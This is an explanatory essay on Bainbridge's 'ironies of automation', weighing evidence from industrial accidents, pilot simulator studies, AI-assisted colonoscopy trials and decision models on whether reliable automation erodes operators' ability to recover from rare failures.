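# Ironies of automation: whether more reliable automation makes failures rarer but more severe

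## Bainbridge's argument and three versions of the claim

In supervised automation, a machine does a task while a person watches, ready to step in. Airliners on autopilot, chemical plants, power grids and some cars work this way. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper in *Automatica* by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating most of a job can leave a person with the hardest parts and less of the skill they demand. A broader claim grew out of her argument, that as automation becomes more reliable, it fails less often but does more harm when it fails. This claim has at least three versions, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

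Filling a fuel tank is a simple example of supervised automation. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, describes a typical terminal. About fifty times a year, a ship pumps petrol ashore for about 24 hours. An automatic gauge measures the level in the tank, and an operator in a control room watches the reading and tells the ship when to stop. If the level gets too high, the gauge sets off an alarm. A separate switch can stop the flow automatically. While all of this works, the operator has very little to do.

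On the evening of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire was filling with petrol. The tank had a gauge for staff to watch and an independent switch that should have shut the operation down, according to the official report, the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) reports that from about 3 a.m. the gauge showed an unchanging level while petrol kept arriving at 550 cubic metres an hour. The tank should have been full by 5.20, but the pumping continued. The switch also failed, and the overflowing petrol formed a vapour cloud that exploded.

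The stuck gauge was an automation failure, which occurs when an automatic system stops, acts wrongly or meets a situation it was not designed for. Takeover is the moment when a person must resume a task the automation was doing. The recovery probability is the chance that a backup, human or automatic, prevents harm after the automation fails. Tank 912 had two backups, the staff and the switch, and neither prevented the overflow. Researchers define "failure" differently. The definitions collected in *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) range from a single broken component to a mismatch between what a system does and what its users expect, so a failure rate (failures per flight, per mile or per task) is hard to interpret without knowing which events were counted.

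### What Bainbridge argued

After investigators named operator errors among the causes of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, managers, designers and regulators called for eliminating the operator, as Strauch recalls in a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge's paper, written amid these calls, helped to explain why eliminating the operator would make matters worse. Strauch found that 1,800 scholarly works had cited her paper by November 2016.

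Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so tries to design them out of the system. But designers make mistakes too, and she thought these could be a major source of operating problems, though she conceded that people who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them. Designers also automate only the tasks they can work out how to automate, and leave the rest to the operator. Nobody chose those remaining tasks because people are good at them, and often nobody gave much thought to supporting the person who has to do them.

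The operator's remaining job is usually to monitor the automatic system and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it is not working.

Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions. A novice overcorrects, and the process swings around the target. This skill fades without use (later experiments have measured the loss), especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. A former expert who has spent years monitoring a screen may therefore perform like a novice when they have to take over. They will also have trouble interpreting the plant's behaviour, because an odd response could be a symptom of the fault or the result of a clumsy adjustment. When a takeover is needed, something is already wrong with the process, so the operator has to take unusual actions. Bainbridge concluded that an operator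 at that point needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. An operator who is out of practice has less skill, and also has more work because they must correct their own overcorrections.

Diagnosing a fault also takes knowledge. People easily recall only what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the effect. They mostly forget classroom theory if they don't practise it. The people supervising automated plants around 1983 had once run them by hand. The new systems were, in Bainbridge's words, "riding on their skills", and she worried that later supervisors would not have those skills. Operators also need a current picture of what the process is doing and will do next, which researchers now call situation awareness. This picture takes time to form, so operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before taking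 over to get the feel of the process. A supervisor who has to act at once does not have that time and must decide on very little information.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was harder than it looks. She cited laboratory work on vigilance which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where hardly anything happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has broken. Operators will not carefully check a system that has run acceptably for a long time, a tendency now known as automation complacency. Making them keep a written log does not prevent this, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

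Bainbridge called a second problem more serious, and it would remain even if the operator never tired or lost attention. A company installs a computer to make decisions because the computer is faster, takes account of more variables and applies more exact criteria than a person can. No person can therefore check in real time that it is applying its rules correctly. A supervisor can at most judge, at a more general level, whether a decision looks acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is hard to see why the supervisor should overrule the computer when the two disagree. More conscientious staff or more engaging displays would not solve this problem.

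Bainbridge makes a later point that bears directly on severity, which is that automatic control can hide a worsening fault by correcting small deviations as they arise. If a tank in a manually run plant has a slow leak (the example is not hers), operators have to keep topping it up and soon wonder why. Under automatic control, the level holds steady and operators lose those early warnings. When the controller can no longer compensate, it may be too late to correct the trend.

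Bainbridge also considered operators' morale. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process back to manual. She thought one of the worst kinds of job is one that is very boring and carries great responsibility, but gives the worker no chance to acquire the abilities that responsibility requires.

She ended this line of reasoning with what she called "perhaps the final irony". Where alarms go off all day, operators get plenty of practice at controlling the process and thinking about it. Where the automation rarely needs help, they get almost none. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training. (Her remedies were largely ways to supply the missing practice, to improve alarms and displays, or to automate the emergency response too.)

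The argument applies more strongly to some systems than to others. Bainbridge was writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. A plant that can shut itself down simply and cheaply may not need a person to take over, but somebody or something has to keep an aircraft flying. The argument also depends on a person being the backup. Bainbridge expected substantial human involvement to continue indefinitely, partly because automating some modes of operation would cost more than the product justified, and partly because she did not expect the public to accept high-risk systems with no human in them.

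Bainbridge drew on studies of control skill, memory, vigilance and display design, and gave no figures on how often automated plants failed or how much damage followed. She argued that automation may enlarge the problems *with the human operator*, which is a narrower claim than one about harm, though restatements tend to blur the two. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, attribute to her a definition of irony as a solution that makes a problem worse, but her own definition required only a result opposite to the one expected. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) states, as something like a law, that the more capable the automated system is, the harder it is for a human to intervene reliably. Even this version concerns the quality of an intervention. The amount of harm also depends on how often anyone needs to intervene, which better automation is supposed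 to reduce.

### Three claims about severity

The idea that automation makes errors bigger came more from aviation. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, which Bainbridge cited, Wiener and Curry (1980) questioned whether automating cockpit tasks eliminates human error. One of their cases was a twin-engined propeller plane that had just left Los Angeles. It carried a device that senses a loss of engine power and feathers the propeller, turning the blades edge-on to the air, so that a hurried crew will not shut down the wrong engine. A hose in the sensing mechanism broke, and the device feathered the propeller of the healthy right engine. The crew then shut down the left engine, the kind of mistake the device was meant to prevent, and the plane ditched in the Pacific, with loss of life.

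Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, wrote that automation creates an opportunity for "new and more serious forms of human error", but also reported that the equipment worked as advertised and was highly reliable. In *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, Wiener (1993) suggested more generally that computer-controlled flight may invite large blunders while eliminating the small errors of manual flying.

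He also reported a test that failed to support it. Airline pilots flew a mission in simulators of two aircraft from the same family, the DC-9-30, which has a traditional cockpit, and the more automated MD-88. *The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication*, which Wiener wrote with five colleagues in 1991, found no significant difference in the severity of the crews' errors, and Wiener notes that two independent analyses agreed. Where performance differed, it was slightly better in the older cockpit. This is decent evidence against a large effect on everyday errors but weak evidence about disasters, because one simulated flight per crew is unlikely to contain the rare combination of events that people worry about, and because the severity of an error differs from the harm that results.

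Anyone trying to test the idea has to decide first what "more severe" means. There are three candidates:

1. **Mean severity rises.** Mean severity is the average harm per failure, counted only over the failures that occur. It goes up if automation removes small failures faster than large ones.
2. **A given failure does more harm than it used to**, because the people or devices that should contain it have become worse at doing so.
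3. **The severe-failure rate rises.** There are more failures above some stated level of harm per unit of use.

Only a rise in the severe-failure rate means, by itself, that disasters have become more common. Mean severity can rise steeply even when failures at every level of harm are becoming rarer. For example, suppose that a million operations produce 90 minor failures causing 1 unit of harm each, 9 moderate ones causing 10 units each, and one severe failure causing 100. Automation then removes 95% of the minor failures, 80% of the moderate ones and half of the severe ones. The last column gives a more pessimistic case, in which severe failures double instead.

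| Per million operations | Cost of each | Before automation | After automation | After, if severe failures double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor failures | 1 | 90 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Moderate failures | 10 | 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Severe failures | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Total harm | | 280 | 72.5 | 222.5 |
| Mean severity | | 2.8 | 10.7 | 26.8 |

In the first case, mean severity nearly quadruples, even though every kind of failure has become rarer and total harm has dropped by almost three quarters. The mean rises because minor failures have declined proportionally more than severe ones, and no individual failure has become worse. Someone who reads only the incident files would still see a marked change, because severe failures have gone from 1 in 100 cases to about 1 in 14.

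In the pessimistic case, severe failures are twice as frequent, but total harm is still lower than before automation. Severe failures would have to reach about 2.6 per million operations before automation did more harm than it prevented. That break-even rate depends heavily on how much harm a severe failure does. If that harm is set at 1,000 instead of 100, with everything else unchanged, the break-even rate drops to about 1.16, so a rise of one sixth in the severe-failure rate cancels all the benefit of having fewer small failures. In fields where a few very large events account for most of the harm (a heavy-tailed distribution), the severe-failure rate is almost the only number that matters.

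### Failure rates and recovery

Bainbridge's own argument is about recovery, and a short formula connects it to the frequency of accidents:

accident rate = automation failure rate × (1 − recovery probability)

Suppose that an automatic system fails once in 1,000 operations and its operators recover from 99% of the failures, so one operation in 100,000 ends in an accident. Engineers then make the automation ten times as reliable, so that it fails once in 10,000 operations, but the operators, who now have less practice and pay less attention, recover from only 80% of the failures. Accidents double to one in 50,000 operations, because the share of failures that end in an accident has grown twentyfold, from 1% to 20%, while failures have become only ten times rarer. If recovery had fallen only to 95%, each failure would have been five times as likely to end in an accident, but accidents would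 still have halved. More reliable automation can therefore make each failure much more dangerous and still make the system as a whole safer.

Process engineers already use a longer version of this calculation. In Chambers's worked example, the tank gauge develops a dangerous fault about once in ten years, which matters only during the 13.7% of the year when the tank is filling. There are two safeguards, an operator's independent check of the level and an automatic cut-off, and each is assumed to stop nine overfills in ten. The high-level alarm is not counted as a safeguard against this fault because it takes its reading from the same gauge. With allowances for weather and ignition, the result is roughly three explosions from this cause per million years, though Chambers warns against using the numbers for any other site. The calculation treats the operator's success rate as constant, but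 if Bainbridge was right, it can fall as the gauge becomes more reliable. A gauge ten times as dependable would cut the calculated risk tenfold, but the entire gain would disappear if operators who had never seen a stuck gauge stopped catching overfills at all.

The recovery probability in the formula has to be the probability of recovery *given that the automation has failed*. This may be well below the operator's ordinary success rate, since situations that defeat an automatic system may well be hard for people too. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) treats a human and an AI system as two checks, with harm only when both miss the same hazard. It supposes that the human finds 80% of hazards and the AI 70%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 6% of hazards. If the AI also misses everything that the human misses, both miss 20%, which is what the human would miss alone.

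Srivastava and Sah (2026) give a fuller decomposition in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. They write expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure leads to harm, times the average size of that harm. The middle term is one minus the recovery probability. They take it to depend on the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out actions. They use the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, when a faulty software release reactivated old code and the orders went out before anyone could stop them. The decomposition is useful, but in the case study Srivastava and Sah work back from the loss to a 98% chance that the release would fail, which treats a single event as if it were a long-run average. They also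 assume that the failure probability does not depend on the degree of automation, so that a firm can work on preventing failures and on containing them separately. In Bainbridge's argument the two are linked, because years without failures reduce the recovery probability.

At worst, operators recover from none of the automation's failures, so accidents can never outnumber those failures. In the example above, the original accident rate was one in 100,000. Once the automation fails less often than that, accidents must be rarer than they were at the start, however badly operators respond. Worse recovery can therefore raise the accident rate only over a middle range, where the automation is reliable enough for operators to lose their skill but still fails more often than one time in 100,000. Wiener and Curry speculated along similar lines. They thought operators of very unreliable equipment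 would expect malfunctions and handle them well, and that very reliable equipment would seldom require that skill. An intermediate level might be "quite insidious", because it gives an impression of high reliability and then fails. This limit applies only to the number of accidents. If each accident also becomes larger, for instance because one fault spreads across a connected network, total harm could still rise.

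Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, built a model in which failures become more harmful while total harm falls. An organisation looks for errors with an automated checker and human reviewers. The reviewers' skill decays unless the organisation pays for practice and training, and the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time. Nobody in the model is complacent, and the organisation bears the full cost of every missed error and foresees the loss of skill. Given a better checker, it still cuts back on practice, because extra human skill catches fewer additional errors while the checker is running. With the most informative checker, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors overall, compared with 15.0% with the least informative one. During interruptions, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. At the start of an interruption that follows a long period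 without one, it misses 78.5%, compared with 25.0%. Reviewers with no specific training would miss 87.4%.

These results come from chosen parameters, not measurements. The checker breaks down equally often in every version, so the model describes a tool that becomes more accurate but not more dependable. It does show that skill can decline without anyone misjudging the costs. The best choice depends on the organisation's goal. If it wants the lowest expected loss, it should take the better checker and accept the weaker reserve of skill. If it must also be able to catch at least half of all errors during any interruption, Gan and Gan calculate that meeting that requirement adds nothing to its costs with either of the two less informative checkers and about 15% with the most informative one.

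## How operators lose skills they no longer practise

In Gan and Gan's model, reviewers lose the same share of their skill in every period without practice. Real skills fade at different rates, so a person who takes over from automation may still do some parts of the job well and others badly. In a classic 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) summarises the results. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls if they had learned these skills well. But they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps they had completed, picturing where the aircraft was, and recognising abnormal situations.

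Skill at hand control probably lasts because people practise it until they no longer have to think about it. Memory for procedures fades sooner, since the operator has to recall each step and keep track of their place. Diagnosis has the added problem that faults are rare and varied. Even someone who runs a machine by hand sees few of them, and practising on one may not help much with another.

### Airline pilots without their usual automation

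Many airlines let pilots switch off the autopilot now and then, and standard procedures require pilots to check what the computers are doing. This might be enough to keep them in practice. Casner and colleagues tested this with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots had almost 18,000 flying hours on average, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a programmed route and works out when each step is due. The copilot was working for the researchers and carried out tasks on request but never pointed out a problem.

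To test hand control, the researchers had the pilots fly some segments on autopilot, some by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which control inputs to make), and some by hand without one. All 16 had trained extensively in the unaided kind of flying early on, but only two still practised it even sometimes. On arrival, they missed 8% of their speed assignments by more than 10 knots on autopilot, 23% with the flight director and 15% without it. None of the differences during arrival and approach was statistically significant. The exception was the missed approach, a busy few minutes in which the pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. There the pilots missed 2 of 32 speed assignments with the flight director and 12 of 32 without it. (The paper's text gives these two conditions the other way round from its table.)

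The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, using radio beacons and paper charts. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, four did not set the final approach course, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Four read a lower altitude off the chart and said it aloud, but did not descend to it. Only one pilot made none of these errors. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the old radio equipment and fly to a beacon, so they had evidently not forgotten how to work it. They struggled to keep up with the flight, which meant checking the chart, working out where they were, and deciding what came next.

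Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them. For the first two, correct readings were available elsewhere in the cockpit. For the third, they blocked the sensors that feed every airspeed indicator.

| Pilots out of 16 who… | Lagging altimeter | Skewed heading indicator | False airspeed on all indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
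| said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| strayed from altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed a problem, but this did not help them much. At least nine must have both diagnosed the altimeter fault and strayed from their altitude because of it. When the airspeed reading was false, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. At the first warning, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust.

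These are poor results for people who are supposed to be the backup, and they suggest a low probability of recovering from some kinds of failure. They are weaker evidence that automation caused the poor performance. The study had no control group of pilots from less automated aircraft, and nobody had measured these 16 pilots earlier in their careers, so the decline is inferred from their memories of thorough training. The inference is especially weak for fault diagnosis, because pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher courses did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that the courses may cover only a few familiar failures, in which case some pilots may never have had the general skill.

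The researchers also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Those who more often thought about something other than the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots need to actively follow the computer's work to keep the skill. It could equally mean that some pilots are more easily distracted, both at work and during the test.

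*The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience* (Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues, 2010), as reported by Gan and Gan, found in simulator tests that airline pilots' manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand without a flight director. Recent practice predicted fine control significantly better than time since flight school, total flying experience, or experience on that type of aircraft. Long-haul crews are the main concern because they make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily.

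That seems to contradict the finding that hand control survives, but the studies measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as a course needle at the end of its scale, and a pilot could become noticeably rougher on the controls without producing many of those. Haslbeck and Hörmann also studied far more pilots, which gave them a better chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hand control does seem to decay, but more slowly than the cognitive skills and with less dramatic results. Neither study randomly assigned pilots to more or less practice, so differences between the people who end up flying different routes could explain part of the relationship between practice and skill.

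### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics in roughly the three months before and the three months after they introduced such a system in late 2021. After the introduction, the system was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

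The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes that happened at the same time, and these clinics had several. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The second group of patients was slightly younger and included more men, and the reason for the colonoscopy was not recorded for over a third of all patients. The two clinics with the highest detection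 rates at the start had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good quarter is followed by a more ordinary one.

The results with AI also give reason for doubt. Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had found without it in the first period, though the difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points, so the expected rate would have been about 36% if neither the patients nor the doctors had changed. They suggest that AI may look better in trials than it really is, because exposure to it depresses the unaided results in the comparison group. That may be right, but the figures would be the same if patients in the second period had fewer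 adenomas.

Even if the fall was real, disuse doesn't explain it well. The doctors did nearly as many colonoscopies without AI in the second period as in the first, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over an average of more than 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues propose that doctors used to the system became less motivated and less focused without it. This would still reduce the recovery probability when the AI is off, but it might be much easier to reverse than lost skill.

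A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which is a rougher measure than counting those with adenomas because it relies on the doctor's estimate of size. The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, the less experienced group's final rate was practically the same as its first. That comparison did not adjust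 for differences between patients, who tended to be older in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still alternating between working with and without it. They suggest that any loss of performance may disappear once the AI has gone. One weakness of their trial is that three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Another is that the whole group had many more months of experience by then, which could have masked a loss. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, though learning over that time could again have hidden an effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling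 only in the Polish study. The case that AI has worn down doctors' skills is not strong, because it rests on one before-and-after comparison with several competing explanations, and a larger trial points the other way.

### Skills that never form

Casner and colleagues say their finding about hand control holds only if pilots first master the skill, and they warn that any future cut in basic flying training may invalidate it. Their 16 pilots had all learned to fly by hand before they came to rely on automation, just as the supervisors Bainbridge described in 1983 had learned manual control first. A workforce trained in this order can hide a problem with manual skills for a long time.

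Suppose operators who learned the job by hand recover from 95% of automation failures and never get worse, while those who learned it with the automation recover from 60%. Each year, one operator in thirty retires and a new one, who learns with the automation, takes their place. After ten years the average recovery probability is still 83%, and it takes thirty years to fall to 60%. If the automation fails once a year, the company can expect about one unrecovered failure in the first decade, compared with 0.5 if recovery had stayed at 95%. The company could not detect a difference that small from its own records.

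Asking operators about their skills may not reveal the loss either. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study of 30 airline pilots who believed they had kept a high degree of skill in basic instrument flying. When they flew five basic manoeuvres without automation, their performance on every one fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

Studies of skill loss do not measure whether automation keeps people from learning a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could consult an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without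 AI.

The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and it averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill a person most needs when AI-written code goes wrong. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI had more bugs to fix. Programmers in that group typically ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group.

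Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Screen recordings showed 12 programmers relying on it to write or repair their code. Grouped by how they used it, they averaged between 24% and 39%. Another 12 asked it conceptual questions or had it explain the code it produced, and their groups averaged between 65% and 86%. The programmers chose their own approach, however, so the better scores may partly reflect differences between the programmers themselves. Participants also had only about an hour, and the stakes were low because they received a flat fee and had no reason to care about Trio afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect from coding agents, which leave the programmer less to do, but they did not test any.

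AI assistance can sometimes help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage once it was gone. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better working independently than those who had trained conventionally, though the comparison included only six doctors. Harm to learning more plausibly comes from automation that does the learner's thinking than from automation in general.

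The timing of any decline in operators' ability to recover from automation failures depends on whether they lost the skill or never learned it. Skill loss appears among operators already on the job, and testers can compare their current and earlier scores. If new operators never learn the skill, the decline appears only as they replace experienced ones, and they have no earlier scores for comparison.

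### Why an organisation may let skill go

An organisation that knew all this might be expected to keep its people in practice. In Gan and Gan's model it still cuts back when its checker improves, and their formula for detecting errors shows why. The formula puts all evidence about a possible error on one scale, on which contributions from different sources add up:

probability of detection = Φ(√(b + h + c) − 1.645)

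Here *b* is what reviewers without specific training can see (0.25 in the illustration), *h* is what trained human skill adds, and *c* is what the automatic checker adds, which is zero when the checker fails. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution, and 1.645 corresponds to raising a false alarm on 5% of sound work. Because of the shape of this curve, evidence has diminishing returns at that false-alarm rate, so another unit of skill adds less when the checker already provides more.

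If an organisation with human skill of 0.48 adds one unit of skill, the formula predicts that detection rises by about 10 percentage points with a weak checker (*c* = 2.25). With a strong checker (*c* = 16), it rises by only about 0.2 points, because the human and checker together already catch over 99% of errors. With no checker, it rises by about 16 points. If the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, the average gain is about 11.5 points with the weak checker but only 3.3 with the strong one. Training costs the same in both cases, so the organisation with the strong checker buys less of it.

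Gan and Gan solved the full problem, in which skill carries over from one period to the next, for three checkers. The table shows what each organisation does after its checker has worked for a long time, and what happens when the checker then fails.

| Checker | Human skill kept | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while the checker works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
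| Least informative | 5.12 | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 2.46 | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0.48 | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Most of the gap at the first failure is temporary, because the organisation resumes training at once and the gap shrinks to about six points after ten periods. The weakness therefore matters most for failures that cause damage quickly.

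These figures are also illustrative and assume that 15% of skill is lost per period. Gan and Gan further assume that everyone knows when the checker has failed, that errors are no more common at those times, and that people contribute independent evidence even while the checker works. The mechanism depends on the last assumption, because if people mattered only during failures, improving the checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable. The effect can also reverse where a tool needs an expert to interpret it, or where a weak checker operates under a very strict limit on false alarms (below about 2.3%). Gan and Gan do not claim that the model is confirmed by the colonoscopy or aviation studies, none of which tracked how much practice an organisation kept and what its people could later do unaided.

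An organisation has more incentive to cut practice if others bear part of the harm. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that pays for only 30% of the damage keeps a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46. When the checker first fails, its operators catch 23% of errors instead of 50%.

Restarting training after a failure also takes time, but the table assumes that the training takes effect by the next period. In a separate example, Gan and Gan suppose that people lose 10% of their skill each period and that new training has no effect until four periods after the failure. To stay above the required skill level until then, the organisation must start with about 37% more skill than it requires.

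## Why people miss or mishandle failures of reliable automation

An operator who has kept every skill can still fail to recover from an automation failure. Recovery requires noticing that something is wrong, working out what state the system is in, choosing what to do and doing it in time, and automation can interfere with each of these steps.

*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes a Michigan experiment on taking over when automation fails. People moved a simulated NASA robot arm past obstacles to a target, judging its position from three camera views. They steered by hand, followed an orange line on the screen that marked the path, or let an autopilot follow the line. The automation worked perfectly through several hours of practice and six trials. On the seventh trial it had the wrong coordinates, and the line led into a table. The alarm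 for nearby obstacles also failed.

The autopilot gave the best results on normal trials but the worst on the seventh, measured by how often the arm hit the table or entered a forbidden zone. The line alone improved normal performance over manual steering and did little harm when it was wrong. People don't lose an established skill in a few hours, so most of the difference probably came from how closely they watched the arm and how well they understood what it was doing.

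### Noticing

People miss failures for two reasons that are easy to confuse. One is the decline in vigilance that Bainbridge cited, which occurs even when monitoring is a person's only task. The other is automation complacency, in which a person with several tasks gives too little attention to the one a machine is handling.

The classic evidence for complacency comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), a study of 40 people using a simple flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail a version with 24 people. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, while an automatic system monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer drifted from its normal position.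 The system usually detected and corrected this. When it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the problem and press a key. The researchers had told participants that the system was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

For half the participants, the system's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block for some, and 9 of the 16 for others. For the other half, its reliability alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. Both groups had been good at spotting malfunctions when they did the whole job by hand, and they did not differ significantly in the first block. From the second block onwards, the group with changing reliability caught significantly more of the malfunctions that the system missed. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block,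 while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low.

In the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment, the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring. The constant-reliability group then improved but still did not catch up. A total breakdown may be easier to notice than an occasional miss because there are more failures to see.

In the 1993 experiments, people whose only task was to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability changed. So people could see the failures, at least over sessions of this length, but missed them when other work competed for their attention. "Complacency" is a slightly unfair word for this, because someone with three jobs has to neglect something, and the job a machine is already doing is a sensible choice.

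Within the constant-reliability group of the 1992 experiment, people whose system caught 87.5% of malfunctions did not detect its misses significantly less often than people whose system caught 56%. The results therefore do not show that people monitor worse as automation becomes more reliable, although these experiments are often taken to show this. If both groups had caught half of the misses, the more reliable system would have been safer, leaving one malfunction per block uncorrected instead of 3.5. However, the experiment divided 24 people among four subgroups, so it could easily have failed to reveal a moderate difference in detection. Its "high" reliability was also far below that of an autopilot or a reactor control system. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could still limit performance when reliability is between 99% and 100%, but they did not test this.

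Wickens stresses that people respond worst to the *first* failure, because they do not expect it at all. Experiments in which automation fails twice every ten minutes may therefore underestimate how often people miss a failure that happens once in a working lifetime.

### Understanding, choosing and acting

Operators can notice a fault and still mishandle it, as Casner's airline pilots did when they spotted faulty instruments but still strayed off course. Operators also need to know what the system has been doing, and someone who has only been watching often knows less about this than someone who has been doing the work. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

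In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris used a car navigation task to test how well people take over when automation fails. Depending on the condition, an expert system either advised people on their decisions or made the decisions for them, and then it failed. People who had worked with more automation had lower situation awareness and took longer to decide once they were on their own. Intermediate levels of automation had a smaller effect than full automation. Participants perceived the basic facts just as well after using automation, but had a weaker grasp of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working through a problem to passively receiving an answer. Wickens links this to the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember what they produced themselves better than what they only read.

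Automation that selects actions also makes the next step harder. An operator who has been choosing actions all along already has some alternatives in mind. A supervisor has to come up with them on the spot, after first deciding to overrule a system that has nearly always been right. (If the supervisor is also wrong about which mode the system is in, even a sensible action can have the wrong effect.)

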